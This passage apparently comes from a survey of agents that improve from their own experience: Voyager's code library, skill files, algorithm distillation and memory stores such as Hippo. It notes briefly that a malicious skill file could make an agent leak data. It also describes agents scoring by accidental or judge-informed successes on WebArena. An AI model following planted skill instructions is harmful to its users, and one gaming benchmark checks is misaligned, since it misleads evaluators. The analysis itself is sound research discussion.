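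A later task requires cobblestone. The program for it, `mineCobblestone`, checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there is none. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. GPT-3.5 describes this program too, and a program for making stone tools can call it without referring to the wooden pickaxe.

### Items and tools

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, a program that uses a language model to split a goal into subgoals and work through them. Each agent had three runs of 160 iterations, where an iteration is one round of prompting. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs, and AutoGPT, the best of the other agents, found 11, 22 and 25. Voyager's average was 3.3 times AutoGPT's, a gap large enough to be convincing even with three runs.

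ReAct never found more than four items, and Reflexion found five in each run. Both were told only to explore and get as many items as possible, with nothing to break that goal into smaller tasks, so their low scores are little evidence about the value of written lessons.

The results for tools are less clear. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach each level, with the number of successful runs in brackets. ReAct and Reflexion never made a wooden tool.

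| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

Wang and colleagues report that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, based on averages of 6 and 92 iterations. However, AutoGPT's average is very uncertain. At 20 iterations, the low end of the stated range, the ratio would be about 3. The paper also reports that AutoGPT made iron tools in all three runs, but the item list for its first run contains no tools. The two sets of results may come from different runs, though the paper does not say so.

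The library explains almost none of this speed. Without it, Voyager still reached the wood level 13 times faster than AutoGPT, and it reached the stone level slightly faster than it did with the library. The library may have helped with iron, but the ranges with and without it overlap. Only one of these six runs reached diamond. That run had the library, but if the library made no difference, a single success would still have had an even chance of coming from a run with it.

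Smyth and Suglia reran Voyager with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, changing the prompts only as much as necessary. The agent took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe, 19 for stone and 25 for iron, though only two of the three runs reached iron within the 30-iteration limit. Smyth and Suglia suggest that progress may have been slower than with GPT-4 because Wang and colleagues wrote the prompts for that model.

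### A new world

The strongest evidence for the library comes from a transfer test. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not done before. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT, and each agent had three attempts of up to 50 iterations.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
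|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) | 39 (1/3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3/3) | 30 (3/3) | 30 (1/3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Compass | 18 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) | 30 (2/3) |

Without the library, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT failed every attempt. When AutoGPT was given the library, it succeeded in four of its twelve attempts. Since nothing else about AutoGPT changed, this is good evidence that the stored programs were useful outside the system that wrote them.

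For Voyager itself, the library mainly saved time. The agent succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts with it and 11 of 12 without it, but the average number of iterations fell from about 30 to 19. These figures exclude the iterations used to build the library. If that took a full run of 160 iterations, the agent would need to complete about 15 similar tasks to save as many.

### Removing one part at a time

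Wang and colleagues also removed parts of Voyager and counted how many items it then found.

| Change | Effect on items found |
|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of the automatic curriculum | 93% fewer |
| No critic | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for writing code | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many |
| No library | Progress levelled off in the later stages |

The random curriculum chose tasks in random order from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so it could assign a diamond sword before the agent had any wood. The 93% drop shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but a sensible fixed order might do nearly as well as GPT-4's choices. The researchers also tested a fixed order, and the agent found fewer items with it than with the automatic curriculum. But that order consisted of only ten steps towards mining a diamond, which is a poor plan for collecting as many different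 items as possible.

The critic helps partly by signaling when to stop. Without it, the agent used all four rounds on every task, even if the first program worked. At that rate, 160 iterations cover only 40 tasks. The 73% drop therefore combines the effects of wasting rounds and moving on after a failure.

### What Voyager did not have to learn

GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft. Voyager could look up facts in a Minecraft wiki, but Wang and colleagues considered this optional because even GPT-3.5 understood the game well. The prompts also contained hints, such as the recipe for a wooden pickaxe and the fact that iron ore is usually underground. Even so, GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

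Voyager also kept its inventory when it died and acted through a high-level programming interface. A single command, `mineBlock`, finds a named block within 32 blocks of the agent, walks to it and collects it. A human player would have to recognise the block on the screen and control each movement. Voyager therefore learned to combine existing commands, mostly using knowledge it already had. Its results do not show how well a library of saved programs would work in an unfamiliar environment where the agent has to discover the rules.

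### Libraries that nobody borrows from

Wang and colleagues measured how often retrieval found the right program, but not how often new programs called a stored one. Reuse has been rare in other systems. *LEGO-Prover* is an agent that writes formal mathematical proofs and stores lemmas (small proved statements) for later proofs. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined the successful proofs it produced with three language models. In the largest test, with GPT-4o mini, the agent retrieved 583 different lemmas and produced 189 successful proofs, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof.

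LEGO-Prover still seemed to benefit from its library with the stronger models. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, it solved 29.3%, against 23.1% for a simpler method with the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing power. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, against 23.1% for the simpler method. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) had already found no direct reuse in LEGO-Prover or in a second system, TroVE.

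Minecraft probably makes reuse easier than mathematics does. Almost every advanced item depends on wood, stone and iron, so a program for obtaining one of them remains useful throughout the game. A lemma written for one proof may have no other use.

### Repairing skills after they fail

Voyager's loop has no step for repairing a stored program that fails later. *Memento-Skills* adds one. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the trajectory and picks the skill most responsible for the failure, and the system rewrites that skill. If the skill keeps failing, the system redesigns it or writes a new one. It also generates a test for each change and undoes the change if the test fails.

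The static baseline in its tests retrieved skills and collected feedback but never rewrote the skills. Both systems used Gemini 3.1 Flash. On GAIA, a set of varied questions that require web searches and other tools, the full system scored 66.0% and the baseline 52.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the full system scored 38.7% and the baseline 17.9%.

The second result is more convincing. The first test, GAIA, had only 65 questions, so the gain was about nine more correct answers. *Memento-Skills* reports that the agent never used most of the skills it had improved in training, so it is hard to say where those nine answers came from. The second test had 342 questions grouped by subject, and the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

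*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) also tested revision. It started with an existing collection of skills and revised it using an agent's attempts at question-answering tasks. The researchers divided the tasks into six groups and added the attempts from one group at a time. The revised skills beat the originals on every group, including those whose attempts had not yet been added.

### Skill files in deployed agents

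Commercial agents now use similar libraries. In Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder can also hold reference documents and programs. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Agent Skills* says that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, builds on it.

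At the start, the harness puts only the name and description of each skill into the context. If the model judges that a skill fits the task, it opens the skill's instructions, and it opens the other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's example is a skill for filling in PDF forms, which includes a program that lists the fields in a form. The model can run this program without reading either the program or the PDF. Voyager, by contrast, picks programs by comparing embeddings and puts the full code of five of them into the prompt.

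People write many of these skills, but agents can write them too. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as it works. OpenAI provides a skill creator that writes a skill from a description of the user's goal. A skill can contain code and instructions, so a malicious one could make an agent leak data. Anthropic recommends checking any skill from an untrusted source.

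### How much skill files help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from areas such as science, finance and software, with and without skills supplied by human contributors. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to training, which covers some fields better than others, so that skills add less in the fields it covers well. The average may overstate the benefit for ordinary work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

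Skills can help most when they contain facts that the model could not have learned in training. Google wrote one about the current version of its Gemini programming interface. Using this skill is closer to looking something up in a manual than to learning from experience. On 117 coding tasks, it raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

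In everyday use an agent also has to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on SkillsBench tasks but made them search a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance fell, and when the researchers removed the skills intended for these tasks, it dropped close to the level of agents without any skills. Even when the right skills were directly available, agents did worse if they had to decide which to load. Li and colleagues disagree on this last point, because agents in their tests usually opened the skills provided, and many of the remaining failures came afterwards.

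### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also asked agents to write their own skills and then solve the tasks using only those skills. All three combinations they tested scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills contained errors stated with confidence.

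These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the skills could contain only the model's existing assumptions. Voyager saves a program after it has run and passed a check, so these agents' results don't test its method. Checking seems to improve model-written skills. In *SkillAxe* (2026), one round of evaluation and revision closed 47% to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills.

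*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that agents wrote from experience. An agent worked through 100 related tasks in a field such as law or finance, received feedback after each one, and could then add or revise skills. A second version kept its earlier context and feedback but maintained no skills. A third started afresh on every task. The researchers ran each version with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three fields and compared the results.

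| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.465 |
| Earlier context and feedback | 0.569 |
| Earlier experience and a library of skills | 0.568 |

The table averages scores, which run from 0 to 1, over the six combinations of model and field. Keeping earlier experience helped, but turning it into skills added nothing on average. The skill library worked better on some tasks that needed a repeatable procedure or an exact output format, while plain history often worked better on open-ended tasks. Storing more skills also didn't mean a model had learned more. GPT-4o, the weakest model Guan and colleagues tested, built a larger library than the stronger models but used it less often.

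## Training a model to improve from its own history: algorithm distillation

Reflexion and Voyager rely on whatever ability a ready-made language model has to use notes about its past. For algorithm distillation, Laskin and colleagues instead trained a model to improve from one attempt to the next, then froze its weights.

### Recording an agent as it learns

The method has three stages.

1. The researchers run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many related tasks. It starts from scratch on each task, and they save every observation, action and reward from its first attempt to its last. They call this record a learning history.
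2. They train a transformer on the histories. It receives a stretch of a history covering several attempts and predicts the action that the algorithm took at each step.
3. They freeze the transformer and give it a new task and an empty context. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context, and the oldest ones drop out once the context is full.

Training minimises the loss

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{n,\,t} -\log P_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid h_{n,t},\, o_{n,t})$$

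The sum covers every step $t$ of every history $n$, with one history per task. At each step, $o_{n,t}$ is the observation, $a_{n,t}$ is the action that the source algorithm took, and $h_{n,t}$ is all earlier observations, actions and rewards in the same history. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the transformer, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that action. The loss is low when the transformer assigns high probabilities to the source algorithm's actions.

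The transformer is never trained to earn rewards. They appear only in the history, as information that helps to predict the next action.

### Why the records must show learning

To predict an action from the middle of a learning history, the transformer must infer how skilled the algorithm was at that point and which actions had already earned rewards, based only on the earlier attempts in its context. It must also account for the algorithm's slight improvement since those attempts. A transformer that predicts well across many tasks has therefore learned a rule for turning a record of attempts into a slightly better attempt. On a new task, it applies this rule to its own record, adds the result to its context and repeats the process.

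A model cannot learn this rule from an expert's records. The expert knows the code to the ten-code lock and enters it on the first try, so the records never show what to do after a wrong code. The records of an agent that is still learning contain many wrong codes and what the agent tried after each one.

Laskin and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of transformer, with equally long contexts, only on expert attempts. In most environments its performance stayed flat or got worse. A new task requires a search, and the expert attempts contained no examples of one.

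They also filled the context with another agent's attempts, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The transformer trained on expert attempts performed about as well as the attempts in its context. The one trained on learning histories improved on them until it was nearly optimal, and it improved faster when the attempts were better.

### Dark Room in numbers

The simplest environment, Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal in one cell. The agent observes only its own coordinates. Each attempt starts in the centre and lasts 20 steps. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays still, and earns a reward of 1 if it is on the goal.

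A goal in the corner is eight moves away, so an agent that knows its location can earn 13 rewards in one attempt. An agent without that knowledge can visit at most 20 new cells per attempt and needs at least four attempts to check all 81. To do well, it has to remember where it has been and, once it finds the goal, return there directly.

The frozen transformer learned to do this on goals outside its training data, and also in a harder version with 289 cells and a single reward per attempt. Laskin and colleagues averaged their results over 100 runs, testing five separately trained transformers on 20 tasks each.

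### Reversed odds, hidden keys and a water maze

A test with slot machines examined whether the transformer had learned how to search for rewards or had only memorised where they usually are. In each task, the agent had 100 tries on a machine with ten arms. The odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward in 95% of the training tasks, and the even-numbered arms were more likely to in 95% of the test tasks. The training histories came from UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms that have often given rewards or that it has rarely tried. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB on the test tasks, so it had learned a way of searching and not just a preference for odd-numbered arms.

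RL², an earlier method, trains a recurrent network by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible over a series of attempts. It did well on the original odds but worse on the reversed ones. In the other environments, Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion steps and used its final performance as a rough upper limit.

In Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be in any of 81 cells, so there are 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training but performed almost optimally on test tasks that were mostly new, matching RL².

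In Watermaze, the agent searches a three-dimensional arena for a hidden platform, seeing only first-person images. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of possible tasks is infinite. The transformer came within 13% of RL² here.

### How much history and how many tasks

The transformer needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts to become nearly optimal. Learning first appeared when the context could hold roughly one attempt, probably because most of the previous attempt is then still in the context when a new one begins. The context never holds the full record of a long run, so a goal the agent found hundreds of attempts ago stays in it only because recent attempts keep reaching that goal.

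The number of training tasks also mattered. In Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on new ones. With 37 to 151 tasks they improved somewhat, and they did best with 1,212 and 2,424. This suggests that a transformer trained on few tasks memorises their solutions, and that it learns a general way of searching only when there are too many to memorise.

### Learning faster than the source algorithm

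The transformer learned new tasks in far fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to how they recorded the histories. In the grid rooms, the source algorithm learned from the pooled experience of 100 copies of the agent running at once, but each saved history contained only one copy's attempts. The agent in each history therefore seems to improve quickly from little experience, and the transformer learns to improve at that pace.

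Deleting nine of every ten attempts from a single agent's histories had the same effect. This cut 2,000 attempts to 200, and the transformer trained on the shortened histories learned much faster than the source algorithm.

The comparison counts only the steps taken on the new task. The single-agent histories covered 2,048 tasks, with 2,000 attempts per task and 50 steps per attempt, or about 205 million steps in total. The transformer's training data also included many rooms with the same layout, while the source algorithm started every task from scratch. The source algorithm still reached a slightly higher final score.

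### How far these results reach

Laskin and colleagues chose environments with short attempts because several had to fit into the context. They name this requirement as the method's main limitation, since a single attempt at an Atari game can take thousands of steps. Their transformers were also small. The one for the grid rooms had four layers and roughly a million weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's. It processed coordinates, actions and rewards instead of language, and its only memory was its context, which it could not search.

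The new tasks also closely resembled the training tasks. The experiments show that training can teach a model to keep improving within a family of tasks after its weights are fixed. They don't show whether ordinary language models respond to rewards in their context without such training.

### Predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which instead predicts the best possible action from a current observation and some past interactions with the task. The interactions can come from any source, including random play, but the training data must include the best action as the correct answer.

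The difference between the two methods is easier to see in symbols. Let $z$ be a possible task and $D$ the interactions in the context. For algorithm distillation, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the ideal prediction as

$$P(a \mid h, o) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, o)\,P_{\text{source}}(a \mid h, o, z)$$

For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer it is

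$$P(a \mid D, o) = \sum_z P(z \mid D)\,\pi^*_z(a \mid o)$$

Both formulas weight each possible task by how well it fits the evidence. The first then uses the action the source algorithm would probably take, and the second uses $\pi^*_z$, the best policy for the task. The weighting in the first formula matters because the context usually holds only part of the source algorithm's history. If the context held the entire history, the weighting would make no difference, because the source algorithm is not given the task either and chooses its actions from its history alone.

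The second formula describes posterior sampling, an established method for balancing exploration against reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) breaks it into three steps: work out how likely each task is given the evidence, draw one at random according to those probabilities, and act as if that task were the real one. The transformer does this implicitly, without listing the tasks.

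For the ten-code lock, the best prediction gives equal probability to every code that has not yet failed, so an agent that draws its next code from this prediction never repeats a failure. The agent explores because its predictions are uncertain, without having been trained to explore. As it gathers evidence, its predictions narrow and it stops exploring.

Lee and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to posterior sampling, assuming that the transformer fits its training data perfectly and that whoever collected the interactions used no knowledge of the task beyond what they had observed. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires a change to the training that they did not make in their experiments.

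In those experiments, the transformer matched the best hand-designed algorithms on slot machines with five arms. In a Dark Room of 10 by 10 cells, random play earned an average of 1.1 rewards per attempt, while the transformer earned 61.5 with that random play in its context. Algorithm distillation did worse when given random play, because it learns to produce a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, not necessarily the best one.

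The best action is often unknown, so Lee and colleagues also trained the model using the actions of ordinary reinforcement learning agents as the correct answers. Performance barely changed and was still better than algorithm distillation's on the same data.

### Learning histories made from noise

Algorithm distillation needs thousands of reinforcement-learning runs for its training data. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) produced artificial histories instead. They took a policy that could already do the task and, with probability $\varepsilon$, replaced each of its actions with a random one. They gradually lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0, so each history began with random behaviour and ended with skilled behaviour, although no learning took place. Transformers trained on these histories still improved from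 attempt to attempt on new goals.

The trained agents could surpass the policies they had imitated. When Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ early, the best behaviour in the Dark Room data earned 6.36 rewards per attempt, while the trained agent earned 14.08. The corresponding scores were 1.0 and 1.74 out of 2 in Key-to-Door, and 0.52 and 0.92 in Watermaze. However, in the two grid rooms, Dark Room and Key-to-Door, the underlying policy had access to the goal's location and headed for it whenever it was not acting at random, so the data were better than their scores suggest. When the policy was so noisy that it rarely reached the door, the agent did not learn to find it.

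The speed of improvement in the records also mattered. In Key-to-Door, the transformer did best when the improvement was spread over 2,000 attempts per goal. With 200 attempts, the records contained too little exploration, and with 10,000, the improvement was probably too slow to be visible within one context. This supports the explanation that the transformer learns from visible progress.

*Vintix* (2025) adapted algorithm distillation to continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* treats the choice of histories as the critical design decision. If tasks can change partway through, it recommends keeping the moments that show when old experience stopped being valid.

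### Longer histories and a searchable store

Ma and colleagues addressed the limited context by adding a second transformer, which compresses the older part of the context into a fixed number of learned vectors when the context fills up. These vectors stay in the context alongside the most recent steps. They tested the system on a slot-machine task interrupted halfway through by a period in which the agent acted at random and earned nothing. A standard algorithm-distillation agent with an equally short context lost its earlier experience and had to explore again. An agent with a much longer context coped with the 50-step interruption it had trained on but did badly when it lasted 100 or 200 steps. The agent with compressed memory coped with every length tested. *METTA* (2026) also uses a learned memory, and reports much lower training costs than transformer-based methods.

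*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the agent a searchable store of its past attempts. The store starts each new task empty, and the agent adds each attempt when it ends. At each step, the system retrieves fragments that resemble the current situation, favouring those from attempts with high returns, and passes them to the transformer. The agent needed only 50 steps of context, while its competitors had 200 to 2,000. It earned the most reward in Dark Rooms of up to 800 cells, and in a set of mazes it was the only method that improved over 30 attempts.

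On unfamiliar robot tasks and video games, the agent scored higher on average than its competitors, but neither it nor any other method improved from attempt to attempt. Schmied and colleagues suggest this is because they trained on too few kinds of task. They also question what the successes in grid rooms mean, because an agent can do well there by copying a successful path from its context. A transformer that only predicts actions does not learn how valuable each action is, so it may also copy bad ones. Ma and colleagues got good results on robot tasks, but they tested on familiar types of task and changed only the positions of objects and goals.

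### Training a language model across attempts

Researchers have since trained language models to use their earlier attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a model with 4 billion parameters try each task up to three times. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection, as in Reflexion, and the next attempt began with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. Unlike Reflexion, their system, LaMer, then updated the model's weights to maximise

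$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\gamma^n g^{(n)}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $g^{(n)}$ is the return from attempt $n$, counting from zero, and $\gamma$ sets how much later attempts count. At the default of 0.6, a success on the third attempt is worth 36% of a success on the first. The model can therefore profit from using an early attempt to gather information. Training also rewarded reflections that led to a better next attempt.

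The table gives the share of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. The ordinary training method is the strongest one Jiang and colleagues tested.

| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 9.8% | 2.7% → 3.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.6% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 73.4% → 75.2% |
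| LaMer | 42.4% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

Two more attempts added 14 to 30 percentage points after LaMer training, compared with 2 to 3 after ordinary training. The LaMer model did worse on its first attempt in Minesweeper and WebShop, which fits the idea that it uses the first attempt partly to explore. Both methods used the same number of training attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts had to run one after another.

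LaMer also did better than ordinary training on two types of household task that it had not trained on, solving 81.0% of one type, compared with 58.1%, and 50.2% of the other, compared with 36.0%.

Written reflections alone worked better than reflections combined with full trajectories. In Minesweeper, the success rate within three attempts was 80.5% with reflections alone, 74.4% with both and 69.5% with trajectories alone. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reflections give the model shorter and more focused guidance.

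### Training only the memory writer

Many agents use a model whose weights are available only to the company that runs it. Researchers can still train a second, smaller model to write its notes. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) did this with Reflexion's self-reflection model. It scored each reflection by the return of the next attempt minus the return of the previous one, and trained the writer to produce reflections with higher scores. This might help because an untrained model's reflection can merely restate the failed plan, as happened in one example after an agent answered a question with two television series when only one was correct. Yao and colleagues report that their method raised success by 36% on AlfWorld with three retries, but by only 4% on WebShop.

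Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, extended the idea to notes that the writer revises over a series of games. Their system, MemoPilot, plays rock-paper-scissors and a form of poker against opponents with fixed habits. After each game, the writer updates a note of at most 512 tokens, while the player's weights stay fixed. The note contains a diagnosis of the opponent, a list of beliefs with confidence levels, and advice for the next game.

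For training, Cai and colleagues ran $G$ series of games in parallel against the same opponent. The note written after game $t$ in series $i$ receives the credit

$$A_{i,t} = r_{i,t+1} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_{j,t+1}$$

where $r_{i,t+1}$ is the result of the next game. A note therefore earns credit only if it leads to a better result than the notes in the other series. In poker, every series received the same cards at the same point, which removed much of the luck. Crediting each note with all later games as well worked much worse, probably because it let more luck back in.

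The table gives average scores over five games. The rock-paper-scissors score is rounds won minus rounds lost in a six-round game, and the poker score is in chips.

| What the player receives | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| The full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes from the writer before training | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
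| A counter-strategy written by experienced players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained writer | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The player did better with the trained writer's notes than with a correct description of its opponent. Knowing the opponent's strategy was evidently not enough, because the player also had to turn that knowledge into moves. A much larger model that was not involved in the training also did better with the notes, scoring 3.27 and 1.31. In poker, however, notes from an untrained Gemini model helped this larger player almost as much, with a score of 1.16.

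Cai and colleagues trained a separate writer for each game and gave the opponents weaknesses that a player could discover. When the opponent changed every two games, the poker score fell from 2.03 to 1.21. The writer had learned not to overreact to a single game, so it was slow to drop beliefs that were no longer true.

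## Choosing what to keep, merge, retrieve and delete

Reflexion hardly had to manage its store, because it kept at most three lessons and dropped the oldest. An agent that works through hundreds of different tasks needs a larger store, since a lesson from its twelfth task may help with its three-hundredth. But Luo and colleagues cite research in which agents got worse as their stores grew without limit, because errors spread through the stores. The designer has to decide which attempts the agent should learn from, what it should write down, how it will find entries again, and when it should change or delete them.

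### Six ways to run a store

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short lessons about strategy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a system that keeps a longer, more detailed "playbook". The table compares both with three older systems.

| System | Learns from | What it stores | How the store changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Past attempts | Written insights | Can revise or remove insights |
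| Agent Workflow Memory | Successes | Recurring routines, written as workflows | Adds workflows |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Successes and failures | One document of strategies and code snippets | The model rewrites the whole document |
| ReasoningBank | Successes and failures | Up to three lessons per attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself | Only adds lessons |
| ACE | Successes and failures | Separate items, with counts of how often each one helped or misled | Adds or updates a few items at a time and removes near-duplicates |

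A sixth system, Hippo, appeared in October 2026. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, use one frozen model for every step:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times, with the same stored lesson, if any, in its context.
2. A judge decides whether each attempt failed, succeeded, or succeeded for the wrong reasons. The model writes a short reflection on every attempt that was not a genuine success.
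3. The model compares the eight attempts and writes one lesson. If all eight were genuine successes, it skips this step.
4. The model compares the new lesson with related ones in the store, then adds it, uses it to replace old ones, or discards it.

Song and colleagues tested Hippo on WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. The scores below are average success rates per attempt.

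| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 37.1% | 39.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 43.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Hippo raised the same four models' scores by 7.0 to 8.1 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, rose from 81.5% to 88.5%.

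The software result is cleaner evidence than the WebArena result, because the WebArena judge could see the correct answers. Song and colleagues gave the two rival systems the same access, so the comparison between systems is fair, but some of the gain may come from learning what the benchmark counts as correct. One question asked how much a customer had spent on home decoration on one day. Without memory, all eight attempts gave the price of the item, $260.69. With Hippo, all eight gave the expected answer, $265.69, which included half of a $10 shipping charge, though a real customer might well have preferred the first answer. The agent had learned this shipping rule from an earlier question about food, after all eight attempts failed and the judge explained why.

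ReasoningBank also did much better in tests by its developers, Ouyang and colleagues, who measured gains of 4.6 to 8.3 points on WebArena, than in tests by Song and colleagues, who measured gains of 0.2 to 1.5. The two groups used different models and partly different tasks, so neither result refutes the other, but the gain reported in a system's own paper is a poor guide to its gain elsewhere.

While it learns, Hippo costs roughly nine times as much per task as an ordinary agent, mostly because it attempts each task eight times. With GPT-5.6 Sol, eight attempts cost $2.17 per task with Hippo and $1.93 without memory. An ordinary agent would make one attempt, for about $0.24.

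### Which attempts to learn from

In tests by Ouyang and colleagues on WebArena's shopping site, learning from failures as well as successes raised one memory method's success rate and lowered another's. ReasoningBank solved 46.5% of the tasks when it learned from successes alone and 49.7% when it also learned from failures, against 39.0% without memory. Agent Workflow Memory fell from 44.4% to 42.2% with failures added. Failures may be riskier to learn from because they show what went wrong but not what would have worked. ReasoningBank has a separate prompt for failed attempts, which tells the model to identify the cause and a way to prevent it, whereas Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines worth copying. The site has 187 tasks, so adding failures changed the results by about six tasks for ReasoningBank and four for Agent Workflow Memory.

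An agent that learns from both successes and failures has to tell them apart, but it can apparently tolerate some mistakes. ReasoningBank uses the agent's own model as the judge, and its judgments were right 72.7% of the time on the shopping site. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, the agent's success rate barely changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE on FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents. The model scored 70.7% without a playbook and 78.3% with one. When the researchers had ACE write a deliberately harmful reflection at every fifth step, the model still scored 76.1%. It fell below its score without a playbook, to 66.7%, only when every reflection was harmful.

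In those FiNER runs, ACE received the correct answers during a separate learning phase. When it had to learn as it went, without those answers, its score fell to 67.3%, and Dynamic Cheatsheet's fell to 68.3%. Without correct answers, ACE did much better on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. It raised the average score there from 42.4% to 57.2%, because failed code gives an agent independent evidence of its mistakes. As with Reflexion, the source of the feedback matters more than how it is recorded.

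Even a correct verdict can mislead if the agent succeeded by accident. The correct answer to some WebArena questions is "N/A", and the benchmark's scorer sometimes accepts an empty reply. Of 7,937 attempts that the scorer accepted, Hippo's judge flagged 412 as successes for the wrong reasons, and in 345 of those the agent had given no final answer. Two people checked a sample of the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 183 of 194 attempts. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge's labels and diagnoses with plain success and failure labels, the agent's success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website.

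In an earlier version of Hippo, one such accident spread to other tasks. The original task asked which software projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the answer was "N/A". The system stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts, although each task had a real answer. Song and colleagues then excluded accidental successes and stopped showing the answer key to the model that writes the lessons. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Since they made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one mattered.

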